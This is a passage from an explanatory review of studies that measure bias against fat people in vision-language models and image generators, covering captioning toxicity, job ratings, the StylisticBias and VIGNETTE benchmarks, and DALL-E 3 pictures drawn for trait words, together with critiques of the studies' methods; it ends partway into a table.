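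Racial stereotypes also changed the result. LLaVA-Gemma's list for obese Asian people included "ugly", but also "industrious" and "workaholic", which contradict the usual stereotype that fat people are lazy. A test that looked only for "lazy" would have missed these words.

Judgements about effort are much more common in the lists for fat people than in those for thin people. For skinny women, LLaVA-Gemma's list included "princess", "goddess" and "beautiful", which concern looks more than effort. InstructBLIP's short list for skinny men, however, included "workaholic".

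GPT-4o's lists did not include "lazy" or "unprofessional", but its words for obese men included "bullying", "loneliness" and "misunderstood". These may come from sympathetic backstories, but they still show fat characters living a narrow range of lives. The absence of harsher words is encouraging, but the researchers caution that the sample was much smaller and that GPT-4, which did the filtering, may have missed the same stereotypes that a closely related model fails to avoid.

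### Fewer words about competence

A model can treat people unequally just by praising some of them less. Howard and colleagues counted how often words from a published dictionary of competence terms appeared in the answers about characteristics. Across all the open models, pictures of obese and old people produced the fewest of these words.

InstructBLIP's average count was much lower for obese men than for skinny men: 3 versus 18 for accountants, 3 versus 23 for computer programmers, and 2 versus 5 for police officers. Obese men had the lowest count of all ten types of person in about two-thirds of the 45 occupations, and tattooed people had the lowest in most of the others. Fat women fared better than fat men, with an average of 10 for obese accountants and 12 for skinny ones.

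An average of 18 is odd for a prompt that asks for five keywords. Either many answers ran well past five or the published figures use a different scale, so the ratios are more informative than the counts. The missing competence words need not mean that the model associates fat men with incompetence. If "overweight" and "chubby" take two of five places, fewer remain for "skilled" or "organised". The effect on a reader might still be similar, since a fat accountant is described by his body rather than his professional abilities.

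GPT-4o's gap was much smaller. In four of its eight occupations, including doctors and chefs, its average was the same for obese and skinny men. In the other four, including programmers and mechanics, it was one word lower for obese men. Tattooed men had the lowest average in most occupations.

Toxicity was concentrated in a minority of answers, so averages matter here. A lower average count, like the lower job-performance ratings in the same study, suggests a broader difference in a model's answers about people, which would affect even users who never see an insult.

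### Whether "fat" itself counts as toxic

Toxicity classifiers such as Perspective learn from comments that people have labelled. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) describes how words such as "woman" and "gay" raised scores because abusive comments in the training data often contained them. "Fat" is likely to cause the same error because people often use it as an insult, so Perspective may give a high score to a harmless sentence that contains the word.

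*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) provides some evidence that Perspective does not score sentences too high because of an identity term. It reports tests with sentences that differed only in that term. The AUC, which is the chance that a toxic sentence scores higher than a harmless one, was between 0.96 and 1.0 for all the English terms. But a high AUC does not rule out the error. If "fat" raised every sentence's score by the same amount, toxic sentences with the word would still score higher than harmless ones with the word, and both would score too high compared with sentences about thin people.

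Howard and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against human judgement. Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers about personality traits, 25 of them from the sets that vary body and gender, without seeing the scores. The three agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was still 0.88 when they added Perspective's labels to theirs, counting any score above 0.3 as toxic.

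They repeated the exercise with 50 answers that described a person as Black. Agreement, with Perspective included, fell to 0.72, partly because the tool flagged harmless sentences that mentioned race and a weapon, such as one about a police officer with a gun. They did not repeat it with answers that mention fatness. Their first sample also came from the personality prompt, which gives a model less reason to mention size than the characteristics prompt does. Some of the toxicity measured in answers about characteristics could therefore come from the words "fat" or "obese" alone.

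This explanation doesn't account for all the results. BakLLaVA's scores were even higher for personality traits than for characteristics, and "lazy", "selfish" and "incompetent" are judgements regardless of how a classifier scores them. The word lists and the competence counts also don't depend on Perspective. The word lists are stronger evidence of a stereotype than the toxicity figures, which are better treated as a guide to where to look.

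Howard and colleagues have published the answers, so researchers could settle the matter by removing words for size and scoring them again. They will need a classifier other than Perspective API, whose last day of service is 31 December 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found that results had shifted when Google silently retrained it. A new model's score would therefore be comparable with the 2024 scores only if researchers rescored the old answers too.

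### Whether the pictures already contain the stereotype

The pictures are another possible source of bias. Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned web images, so when it draws an obese accountant, it may add a stained shirt, a slouch or an unhappy expression. A captioning model that wrote "untidy" would then be describing the picture accurately, and the bias would come from the image generator.

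Cross-attention control reduces such differences but does not eliminate them. Howard, Madasu and colleagues note that larger changes to a picture's structure may require the generator to share less between versions. Making a body much larger changes its outline and the fit of its clothes, so other details can change more too. Only about one in twenty candidate sets passed the filters for body and gender. One of those filters kept sets in which CLIP could recognise the intended characteristics, which may favour pictures that match what CLIP associates with obesity.

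The researchers found that 97.5 percent of the pictures in a sample matched their captions, but the sample came from the sets that vary race and gender. Even if every picture matched its caption, the people captioned "obese" could still look less neat or cheerful than the thin ones. Some words on the lists do suggest visible differences, since "sweaty", "unshaven" and "disheveled" could describe something in a picture, though "selfish" could not.

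Howard and colleagues repeated part of the study with 4,934 real photographs. BakLLaVA again had the highest toxicity, and pictures of Black people again produced the most toxic answers from the open models, so synthetic images cannot be the only cause of the racial bias. The photographs were labeled for gender, race and age but not body size, so this part of the study did not directly measure bias against fat people.

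### How typical the extreme answers are

Most answers in the study were harmless. Even for the prompt about characteristics, MaxToxicity in the sets that vary body and gender averaged 0.14 to 0.23 for the open models, below 0.3, the score at which the human judges and Perspective agreed that a text was toxic. For plain descriptions, the average was 0.05 to 0.07.

MaxToxicity also exaggerates differences because it takes the most and least toxic of ten answers. Some gap would appear by chance even if a model treated everyone alike, and it would tend to grow with the number of pictures, which is one reason not to compare these sets directly with those that combine body type and race, which have 30 pictures each. However, the most toxic answer concerned an obese person three or four times as often as expected, and chance cannot explain that.

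The researchers argue that rare answers matter when many people use a system, and the scale of real services supports this. According to OpenAI, blind and partially sighted testers of Be My AI, an image description tool, were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day by September 2023. If one description in 10,000 contained an insult, that would be two or three insults a day. This figure is only an illustration, since Be My AI ran on GPT-4V, which was not one of the models in the study.

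### The language model inside

Howard and colleagues also tested the language models inside the five open captioning models separately. Instead of a picture, they gave each language model a sentence saying it was looking at a picture of, for example, an obese male accountant, and asked for five keywords about the person's characteristics.

The toxicity of the captioning models correlated with that of their language models. The correlation coefficient r, which is 0 for unrelated measurements and 1 for a perfect linear relationship, ranged from 0.50 for LLaVA-Gemma to 0.77 for LLaVA-7b. The two measures therefore shared between 25 and 59 percent of their variation (r squared).

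The language models received no picture, so a slouch or a stained shirt cannot explain their answers. For body and gender, their 90th percentiles on the characteristics prompt were between 0.23 and 0.32, so much of the inequality was present in text alone. This makes it less likely that the synthetic pictures are the main cause.

Training a language model to use images usually made the problem worse. The 90th percentile was 0.16 higher in LLaVA-13b than in the language model it builds on, 0.14 higher in BakLLaVA and 0.13 higher in LLaVA-7b. It was slightly lower in LLaVA-Gemma. LLaVA-7b and InstructBLIP both build on Vicuna-7b, which scored 0.29, but LLaVA-7b scored 0.42 and InstructBLIP 0.33. The difference between them must come from what their developers added, such as the image encoder, the training data or the training method.

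A correlation does not prove that the language model causes the captioning model's bias. Perspective scored both sets of answers, so if it scores text too high for containing the word "fat", it would raise both scores. The text version also states that the person is obese, while a captioning model has to detect this from the image and may not mention it. Still, a language model that responds to "obese" with insults is a plausible source of the bias, and Howard and colleagues suggest reducing bias in the language model before adding images.

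### Descriptions by newer models

These results cannot be applied to the models of late 2026, and newer studies of image descriptions offer only indirect evidence on body size. *VisBias* (2025) compared descriptions by models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 Vision. Descriptions of women and men differed mainly in pronouns and in words for clothes and hair, such as "blazer", "tie" and "ponytail". This is consistent with the low toxicity of plain descriptions in the 2024 study, but it concerns gender rather than body size.

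*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recorded unsupported interpretation separately from stereotyping. One description interpreted a woman's direct gaze as a way of compensating for poor sight, although nothing in the picture suggested she had trouble seeing, and praised her resilience. The audit counted this as unsupported interpretation but not as stereotyping. A similar audit for body size could catch a caption that admires a fat person's "confidence" at the beach, which a toxicity score would miss. *StylisticBias* (2026), which belongs with the research on ratings, examines how visual cues affect newer models' judgements of people.

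### Body size in alt text

Alt text is a written description of an image that screen readers can read aloud to blind users. A rule against mentioning body size would prevent some insults, but it would also deny blind users information that sighted people see at once.

Many blind people want descriptions of people's appearance. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which blind and partially sighted people asked for detailed descriptions of people, including their physical appearance on social networks. They wanted different details in different settings, such as a dating site and a news story. Some thought concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity categories, unless a category such as race or disability was central to a photograph's meaning. Testers of Be My AI also told its developers that they wanted to know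 what they and the people they met looked like.

These findings are relevant to body size, though none is specifically about it. "A fat man in a grey suit" describes what is visible, whereas "an obese man" adds a diagnosis. A blind person who asks how a jacket fits, or what someone on a dating site looks like, has a good reason to want body size mentioned. Mentioning it would usually be a distraction in the alt text for a photograph of a finance minister presenting a budget.

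Even a well-meant answer can focus too much on size. When testers asked an early version of GPT-4V to advise a woman in a picture, it concentrated on body weight and body positivity, though nobody had mentioned either. OpenAI responded by making the model refuse such requests. For alt text, a more useful rule would be to mention size when the user asks or the setting makes it relevant, and to apply the same rule to thin people, because mentioning size only when someone is fat treats thinness as the norm, even if the wording is polite.

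## How vision-language models rate people of different body sizes

A captioning model reveals a bias only when it mentions the trait. A rating or a two-way choice requires an answer about every person, so researchers can measure even small average differences. These tests are less realistic, because the model has to judge people it might otherwise only describe.

### Job ratings from a picture

Howard and colleagues also asked their five open models to rate the workers in the generated pictures. Every prompt included the person's occupation. In four prompts, they asked for a score from 1 to 10 for the first impression in a job interview, job performance, friendliness or competence, and in a fifth they asked what salary the model would offer. They encouraged a judgement in the friendliness and competence prompts by claiming that, according to a new study, looks alone can predict such qualities.

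A picture doesn't show how well an accountant works, so these ratings have no correct values. The researchers compared only the averages, which should be about the same for every group if a model is unbiased. The averages differed by body size but were mostly similar across race and gender. For example, LLaVA-7b's average performance ratings for the twelve combinations of race and gender all fell between 8.46 and 8.68.

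| Average job-performance rating | Skinny men | Obese men | Skinny women | Obese women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 8.81 | 3.37 | 8.62 | 4.84 |
| LLaVA-7b | 8.60 | 7.00 | 8.67 | 7.04 |
| LLaVA-13b | 8.30 | 7.10 | 8.47 | 7.41 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.82 | 8.56 | 8.93 | 8.62 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 7.99 | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.92 |

Every model rated obese people lower, but the gap ranged from more than five points in BakLLaVA to less than 0.2 points in LLaVA-Gemma. BakLLaVA's interview scores showed a similarly large gap, averaging 7.5 for skinny men and 2.4 for obese men.

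Labelling people "skinny" raised their ratings little, if at all. Young and tattooed people, whose captions did not mention size, scored close to skinny people on job performance. But most of these people were probably thin too, so the ratings lack a comparison with people of average size.

The gap also depended on which pictures were used. In the sets that combine body type with race, LLaVA-7b's gap shrank from about 1.6 points to between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on race. BakLLaVA's gap was at least 2.4 points for all six races.

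A model's numerical ratings did not always match the words it used to describe people. InstructBLIP used far fewer competence words for obese men than for skinny men, but rated obese men higher for competence (8.79 against 8.53). It rated them lower for friendliness, as the other four models did, which contradicts the stereotype of the jolly fat man. An audit that used only one kind of question could have missed InstructBLIP's bias or exaggerated it.

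Salary offers did not follow this pattern for men. InstructBLIP's answers to this prompt were unusable. The other four models all offered obese women less than skinny women, but three of them offered obese men more than skinny men. For example, LLaVA-13b offered obese men about $40,900 and skinny men about $35,800. Apparent age may be part of the reason, since the models generally offered young people less and thin men may look younger, but it would not explain why the models offered obese women less than skinny women.

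### StylisticBias

*StylisticBias*, published in June 2026, tested newer models, including Google's Gemma-4 from the same year. The researchers used the image generator Imagen 4 to make 500 portraits of people who varied in age, gender, ethnicity and body type. In the benchmark, 154 are labelled thin, 186 normal and 160 obese. All show the head and shoulders against a white background, with a neutral expression and no glasses, jewellery or make-up.

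The researchers then used a second Google model to edit each portrait, changing one feature at a time, such as hair, glasses or clothes. This produced about 25,000 images. They dropped edits that were too subtle or looked implausible, which left 15,726 images for the models to judge.

For every image, six open models had to choose between two descriptions of the person, such as "competent" and "incompetent". The 25 pairs covered personality, behaviour, relations with others, wealth and looks. The prompt told the models to go by visible appearance and added that no answer was correct or preferred, which was meant to discourage refusals. Models often favour the first option or the letter "a", so the researchers asked each question three times in each of four arrangements, giving 12 answers per question and about 28 million in total.

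The preference score is the share of valid answers in which the model chooses the favourable description. If a model answers "conscientious" nine times and "careless" three times, the face scores 0.75 for that pair.

To compare groups of people, the researchers calculated what they call Variation Strength. For each of the 25 pairs, they averaged the preference scores within each group and took the standard deviation of those averages. They then averaged the 25 standard deviations:

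Variation Strength = mean over all pairs of (standard deviation of the groups' average preference scores)

It is 0 if a model treats all groups alike and can reach 0.5 at most. The following example uses invented scores and only two pairs.

| Pair | Thin | Normal | Obese | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious or careless | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.108 |
| Honest or fraudulent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.014 |

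In the first row, the three groups differ from the mean by 0.10, 0.05 and −0.15. The squared differences average 0.0117, and the square root of that is 0.108. Averaging the two rows gives a Variation Strength of 0.061. Swapping the thin and obese scores would not change the result, because the measure shows how far apart the groups are but not which one the model prefers.

### Age and body type had the largest effects

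The table gives the Variation Strength for the 500 unedited portraits. The last column shows the share of the 25 pairs in which body type made a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Age | Body type | Ethnicity | Gender | Pairs with a body-type difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 96% |
| Pixtral | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 100% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.085 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 80% |
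| InternVL3 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 68% |
| Gemma-4 | 0.066 | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 56% |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 76% |

The paper's introduction gives 0.075 for body type and 0.069 for age, but these appear to be swapped, since the individual models' figures average to the values shown here. Body type still mattered more than age in three of the six models, and more than gender in all of them.

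With three body types, an average standard deviation of 0.069 means that the most and least favoured types were about 15 to 17 percentage points apart on a typical pair. For men and women, the average of 0.030 corresponds to a gap of 6 points. *StylisticBias* reports that the models judged obese faces less favourably on both warmth and competence, but it does not give scores for each body type, so the size of the penalty for any particular trait is unknown.

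Between Gemma-3 and Gemma-4, two generations of one model family, Variation Strength for body type fell by 23 percent, from 0.061 to 0.047. It fell by 22 percent for age, 30 percent for gender and 32 percent for ethnicity. One possible reason for the larger declines for gender and ethnicity is that developers test for racial and gender bias more often than for weight bias. The comparison is imperfect because the Gemma-3 model had 12 billion parameters, while the Gemma-4 model used only about 4 billion at a time. All six models are small by the standards of 2026, so their results provide little evidence about the large commercial systems most people use.

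### Formal clothes helped obese people more

Business clothes raised the average preference score by 0.167 for obese people and 0.094 for thin people. Worn or damaged clothes lowered it by 0.137 for obese people and 0.182 for thin people. The researchers suggest that strong signals of self-presentation can partly offset bias about body type.

A simpler explanation is that obese people had lower starting scores. The preference score ranges from 0 to 1, so a group that starts low has more room to gain and less to lose. Elderly people, whom the models also judged less favourably, benefited more from business clothes too.

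Changing the clothes may also have changed the body. The original portrait showed only the head and shoulders, but the clothing edits required a full-length picture, so the image generator had to invent the rest of the person. Its instructions specified the person's gender, face and outfit but not their body size. If it drew some obese people with slimmer bodies, that would have raised their scores whatever they wore. Consistent with this, all nine clothing styles changed obese people's scores more favourably than thin people's, even streetwear, which lowered both. Slimmer bodies can't explain everything, though, because a full beard also helped obese men more than thin men, and that edit kept the close-up view.

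The result therefore only weakly supports advising fat people to dress up for an AI system. Even if the effect is real, they would have to dress more formally than thin people to get the same rating.

### Different faces and no choice about laziness

*StylisticBias* tested hair and clothes by editing pictures of the same person, but it tested body type by comparing obese and thin faces that Imagen 4 had generated separately. Averaging over about 150 faces per group evens out individual differences, but Imagen 4 may have added stereotypes to the obese faces, and the pictures in the 2024 study carry the same risk. Making the same face fatter and thinner would be a better test, although an editing model could also add stereotypes.

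None of the 25 pairs was "lazy or diligent". The closest was "conscientious or careless", since psychologists count diligence and self-discipline as parts of conscientiousness. But a careless person can still work hard, so even a large difference on this pair would not show that a model links body size with laziness.

Edits to details such as clothing and glasses hardly changed the models' scores for honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness, but changed those for stylishness and wealth a lot. Because these figures measure the effect of the edits, they do not show that the models rated fat and thin people as equally honest.

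### Who seems to struggle with a task

In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three open models compare two people in generated pictures placed side by side. Both people were doing the same activity, such as programming, cooking or rock climbing. The researchers asked the models who was having difficulty, who was better at the activity, who enjoyed it and who hated it. The models attributed difficulty more often to obese people, as they did to people who were bald or tattooed.

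That answer might have some physical basis for rock climbing, but it would have none for programming or reading, which are also among the 75 activities. The paper does not break down the result for obese people by activity, so it is unclear whether the result reflects assumptions about physical fitness or a general stereotype that fat people are less capable.

The comparison also depends on who else was in the picture. The researchers showed obese people only beside people they had defined by another physical trait, such as "fit" or "muscular". Almost anyone might seem to struggle more beside someone fit or muscular. Underweight people also seemed to struggle more beside attractive people.

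The answer options named the two people by their traits, so the word "obese" could have influenced a model regardless of the picture. Raj and colleagues checked this by repeating some of their questions about whom to choose for a role, this time with the options "the left person" and "the right person". The results barely changed for many groups, but for some they shifted strongly or reversed. Some of the errors may have come from models confusing left and right.

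The questions about roles included whom to hire as a cook. Across all the roles, the three models chose fat people less often. A later revision of the paper tested newer models on cooking alone and found a different pattern. The original open models often chose fat people as cooks, perhaps because of the stereotype of the fat chef, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did so far less often, and Qwen3-VL-30B rarely chose obese people. The newer models are the most capable in any of the tests described here, but the evidence about them is very thin. The revision used 100 pairs of pictures to cover more than 160 kinds of people, so each kind can have appeared only once or twice on average, and one answer could move a group from never chosen to always chosen.

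Raj and colleagues came closer than *StylisticBias* to asking about laziness. They showed the models pairs of plain portraits and asked which person was "energetic" and which was "lethargic", and did the same for "ambitious" and "unambitious". They do not discuss the answers for obese people in the paper, but they have released their full results, so others could extract those answers without running a new experiment.

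### Whether size acts separately from attractiveness

People tend to assume that good-looking people are also clever and trustworthy, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. If a model has the same tendency and treats fat people as unattractive, it could rate them as less competent without directly associating fatness with incompetence.

The halo effect is well documented in these models. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, applied a beauty filter to photographs of 462 real people, leaving their clothes, expression and background unchanged. Human raters found 96 percent of the people more attractive after filtering and nobody less attractive. Seven open models made 91 two-way choices about each photograph, such as whether the person was confident or insecure. On average, the filter affected the models' answers in 86 percent of these choices. In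 95 percent of the choices where a halo effect could appear, the models attributed the positive trait more often to attractive people. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, found a similar link in faces generated by Stable Diffusion.

Gulati and colleagues compared the same faces with and without a beauty filter. This is a stronger design than comparing different faces, because each person serves as their own control. But they did not vary body size, so the study cannot show whether size has an effect of its own. Many beauty filters also slim the face. If this one did, a small part of the measured effect of attractiveness could be due to apparent weight.

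Attractiveness probably explains some of the lower ratings for fat people, but it is unlikely to explain everything models associate with fatness. The captioning models in the 2024 study used words such as "sedentary", "overeating" and "lazy", which reflect a specific stereotype about fat people rather than a general dislike of plain faces. *VIGNETTE* is harder to interpret because its measures conflict. By one measure, the models also seemed to portray attractive people as struggling with tasks, which would suggest that looks alone do not explain obese people's difficulty scores. By another, they associated good looks with competence.

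The data from *StylisticBias* could help test whether attractiveness explains the difference, because "attractive or unattractive" was one of the 25 pairs. Researchers could compare thin and obese faces that a model called attractive equally often. If the model still chose "careless" more often for the obese faces, attractiveness would not fully explain the difference. A new experiment could go further by editing the same photographs for both size and attractiveness, so that each person appeared in all four combinations.

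### Hiring and medical decisions

A model given only two choices has to judge the person, but a recruiter or doctor using the model would usually accept "I can't tell". Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) offered that option in *FairLens*. They gave eight models 1,505 photographs of real faces with questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions included the evidence needed to answer them, such as a statement that a candidate had all the qualifications. Others were about something that can't be determined from a face, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, and the correct answer was "Cannot tell".

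Llama-3.2-Vision answered the impossible questions 99 percent of the time, LLaVA-1.6 82 percent, Qwen3-VL 32 percent, InternVL3 8 percent and GPT-5.2 7 percent. Khazaie and colleagues did not compare people by body size, only by gender, race and age, but their results help show which biases are likely to matter in practice. LLaVA-1.6 had the strongest body-type effect in *StylisticBias* and seldom declined to judge, so users would probably encounter its bias. InternVL3 also judged people by body type when it had to choose, but it may rarely do so when it can abstain.

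The models did best on hiring, where they answered correctly 82 percent of the time on average, against 57 percent for healthcare. The researchers attribute this to the hiring questions that included a candidate's qualifications. Howard and colleagues provided no such information for their job ratings. A CV might therefore reduce the penalty for fat applicants, or a model might interpret the same CV less favorably when it comes with a photograph of a fat person.

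*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tests how the wording of clinical notes affects language models' decisions. One patient, a man with a BMI of 40 and knee pain, has a neutral and a stigmatising version of his notes. In the stigmatising version, he "failed to" start a recommended therapy and is only "supposedly" following his diet. Both phrases reflect the stereotype that fat patients make no effort. The test uses only text and varies the doctor's language rather than the patient's size, so it measures how models respond to bias that a person has already expressed.

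A test of body size in medical images would also need a different standard of fairness from a test of hiring. Giving everyone the same advice isn't necessarily fair, because weight can be relevant to a sore knee or the risk of diabetes, though not to whether a cut finger needs stitches. Researchers could pair each complaint with photographs of the same patient at two sizes, then check whether the model recommends the same examination when size is irrelevant and still suggests causes other than weight when size is relevant.

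## Which bodies image generators draw for words such as lazy and greedy

Rating tests show a model a picture of a body and measure how the model judges it. With image generators, the prompt contains the judgement, such as "lazy", and the model draws a body to match. *Decoding Fatphobia*, in which Warren and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, is still the most detailed study of which bodies go with which words.

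### Forty words and four thousand pictures

Warren and colleagues completed the prompt "photo of a person who is" with different words for traits. They collected words that recur in scholarship on weight and morality and matched them with opposites to make 20 pairs. Some pairs concern effort or self-control, such as "lazy" and "diligent". Others concern religion ("ungodly" and "godly"), intelligence, cleanliness or money.

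The researchers generated 100 images for each of the 40 words, rerunning any prompt that a safety filter blocked. Some of the 4,000 images showed more than one person, so the results cover 4,028 people.

Four raters from the researchers' group scored every person from 1 (extremely thin) to 10 (extremely fat), using a row of reference bodies adapted from a published guide that matches pictures of bodies to BMI. Each person's score is the average of the four ratings. Scores of 1 to 2 count as underweight, 3 to 5 as normal, 6 to 7 as overweight and 8 to 10 as obese. "Fat" covers overweight and obese.

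### Heavier bodies for negative words

The people DALL-E 3 drew for negative words had an average score of 3.80, against 3.26 for positive words. Both averages are in the normal range, and a difference of about half a point would be hard to see in a single picture. But the negative word produced heavier people in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of those.

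The contrast is much sharper at the heavy end of the scale. DALL-E 3 drew 138 fat people, all for negative words, and none among the 2,023 people it drew for positive words. The table shows eight of the pairs.

| Negative and positive word | Average score, negative | Average score, positive | Fat, negative | Underweight, negative | Underweight, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluttonous, moderate | 6.60 | 3.31 | 52% | 2% | 24% |
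| Immoderate, austere | 4.91 | 3.20 | 23% | 6% | 25% |
| Lazy, diligent | 4.58 | 3.17 | 18% | 5% | 40% |
| Greedy, charitable | 4.54 | 2.94 | 12% | 0% | 57% |
| Inept, competent | 3.88 | 3.13 | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Sinful, virtuous | 3.61 | 3.31 | 0% | 6% | 28% |
| Weak-willed, strong-willed | 3.58 | 3.60 | 1% | 17% | 19% |
| Poor, wealthy | 2.47 | 3.31 | 0% | 87% | 20% |

Of the 100 people drawn for "lazy", 12 were overweight and 6 were obese. The people drawn for "diligent" were working, exercising or studying, and 40 of them were underweight. Underweight people were even more common for "charitable", making up more than half of those drawn. The charitable people were typically doing community service. Many of the fat people drawn for "greedy" were overeating or hoarding money.

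DALL-E 3 reversed the usual pattern for "poor" and "wealthy", drawing most poor people as malnourished and most wealthy people at a normal weight. Neither word produced anyone fat. Warren and colleagues call this picture of poverty outdated because healthy food is often scarce in poor parts of the United States, and poverty in the country is now often associated with fatness.

Five words, "gluttonous", "immoderate", "lazy", "unhealthy" and "greedy", accounted for 119 of the 138 fat people. "Sinful", "immoral", "bad", "ungodly" and "unintelligent" produced none. "Weak-willed" produced only one, although it is very close to the common belief about fat people. DALL-E 3 therefore seems to have linked fatness with idleness and consuming too much, rather than with bad character in general.

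One possible reason is that a photograph can show laziness with a couch or greed with a table full of food, and these props may make a generator more likely to draw a fat body, while a weak will has no obvious props. The study did not test the props separately, so it can't confirm this.

### The averages without "gluttonous"

"Gluttonous" means eating too much, so a fat person drawn for that word is weaker evidence of a stereotype about character than one drawn for "greedy". Warren and colleagues acknowledge that it is the only one of their words with a firm link to weight, but they include it in their averages. Their published figures make it easy to remove. The averages for the 20 negative words add up to 75.97:

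With "gluttonous": 75.97 ÷ 20 = 3.80

Without it: (75.97 − 6.60) ÷ 19 = 69.37 ÷ 19 = 3.65

The positive average stays at 3.26 without "moderate", so the gap shrinks by about a quarter, from 0.54 to 0.40 points. The share of fat people among those drawn for negative words falls further:

With "gluttonous": 138 ÷ 2,005 = 6.9 percent

Without it: (138 − 52) ÷ (2,005 − 100) = 86 ÷ 1,905 = 4.5 percent

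"Immoderate" has a milder form of the same problem, since people can be immoderate about many things but DALL-E 3 often showed them overeating. Also leaving it out lowers the share to 3.5 percent. But "poor" lowers the average for negative words for reasons that have little to do with character, and removing it would widen the gap again. None of these choices affects the results for "lazy" and "greedy", or the absence of fat people in images for positive words.

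The paper contains several misprints. The average for "lazy" is 4.58 in one table and 4.85 in another. The first must be right, because subtracting the 3.17 for "diligent" gives the published difference of 1.41. "Austere" appears as both 3.20 and 3.02, and only 3.20 fits. The row for "gluttonous" lists 1 percent as overweight, so its categories add up to only 91 percent. Changing that figure to 10 percent makes the row add up to 100 and agrees with the paper's overall totals. The paper also gives the difference between the two overall averages as 0.57, though 3.80 minus 3.26 is 0.54. According to the text, ten negative words produced fat people, but the table shows eleven.

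### Few fat people anywhere

Across all the prompts, 3.4 percent of the people in the images were fat, compared with 73 percent of American adults. Another 24 percent were underweight, compared with 1.6 percent of Americans.

Using the 73 percent figure probably overstates the shortfall somewhat, because it includes everyone with a BMI of 25 or more. Someone with a BMI of 26 can look average in a photograph, so raters who had only a picture may have placed such people in the normal range. Obesity is harder to miss, yet only 2.1 percent of the people drawn were obese, compared with 42 percent of American adults.

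Comparing pictures with a population also assumes that pictures ought to match it. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, distinguish this standard, proportional representation, from demographic parity, under which every group has an equal share. Equal shares may be reasonable for men and women, but they make little sense for weight. With four weight categories, a quarter of the people drawn would have to be underweight, which is about the share DALL-E 3 produced. Matching the population is more sensible, but a global service would need to decide which population to match, since fat adults are much less common worldwide than in the United States.

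Smith and colleagues also criticise audits that measure the distance from an ideal without stating what distance is acceptable. Warren and colleagues set no such limit. This hardly matters when the gap is this large, but without a limit it would be difficult to judge a newer generator that drew 30 percent of people as fat.

### Fat people only for negative words

The link between fatness and laziness can be measured without population figures. If body size had nothing to do with the trait, "lazy" and "diligent" would produce the same share of fat people, whatever that share was. DALL-E 3 drew 18 percent of people as fat for "lazy" and none for "diligent."

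Even for "gluttonous", the word with the strongest stereotype, only 52 percent of the people drawn were fat, a smaller share than among American adults. Drawing more fat people for "diligent" would reduce both the stereotype and the underrepresentation of fat people.

The two findings could affect a viewer differently. Suppose a teacher generates pictures of intelligent, competent and healthy people for a classroom wall. No single picture would look wrong, so the teacher might not notice that all the people are thin or of average size. A fat pupil might notice and take the pictures to mean that people like them do not belong in that group.

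The stereotype is also hard to see from one prompt. Someone who asks only for lazy people will mostly get people of normal weight, who made up 77 percent of the total for that word. But someone who sees pictures for many words will see fat people only where the word is unflattering, and no fat scientists or volunteers. The study did not show the pictures to viewers, so these effects are possible but unmeasured.

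### Limits of the DALL-E 3 study

No one drawn for the positive words counted as overweight, but a few people would have if the cutoff had been slightly lower. The heaviest people drawn for "good" and "strong-willed" scored 5.75, just below the cutoff of 6. A person gets that score if, for example, three raters choose 6 and one chooses 5.

The absence of fat people in the images for a single word could also be due to chance. If 3 percent of the people DALL-E 3 draws for "diligent" were fat, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The result for all the positive words together is much more reliable, because finding none among 2,023 people would be unlikely if the true share were above about 0.15 percent.

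The raters belonged to the researchers' group and may have known what the study expected to find. The paper does not mention hiding the prompts from them and gives no figure for how closely they agreed. A rater who saw the word "lazy" might score a borderline body a little higher. That could explain some of the small differences, such as the 0.3 points between "sinful" and "virtuous", but not an average score of 10. Warren and colleagues have published the images and ratings, so others could rate the images again without seeing the prompts.

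The researchers took the trait words from scholars who had already argued that people link these traits with weight. This is a sensible way to look for a known stereotype, but an average over such words is weak evidence about negative words in general. All the prompts were in English, and words such as "gluttonous" and "godly" have a religious history that their translations might not share.

Another complication is that a language model rewrites prompts for DALL-E 3. It might turn "a person who is lazy" into a paragraph about a heavyset man on a sofa surrounded by snacks. The stereotype would then come from the language model rather than the image generator. Warren and colleagues do not discuss the rewriting. Researchers could separate the two sources by saving the expanded prompts and counting how often they mention body size. The distinction doesn't matter to users, who see only the picture,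 but developers could use it to decide which model to fix.

The researchers did not analyse gender, race or age. If DALL-E 3 drew more middle-aged men for "greedy" and more young women for "charitable", that could explain part of the difference in weight.

### Body types in Stable Diffusion and Flux

Two other studies from 2025 recorded body size in generated pictures. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) generated more than 16,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model from 2022, and Flux-1, a newer one from 2024. The images covered 160 topics, including traits, actions, jobs, emotions and political beliefs. Several raters judged by eye whether the people pictured were underweight, average or overweight.

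| Model and type of trait | Underweight | Average | Overweight |
|---|---|---|---|
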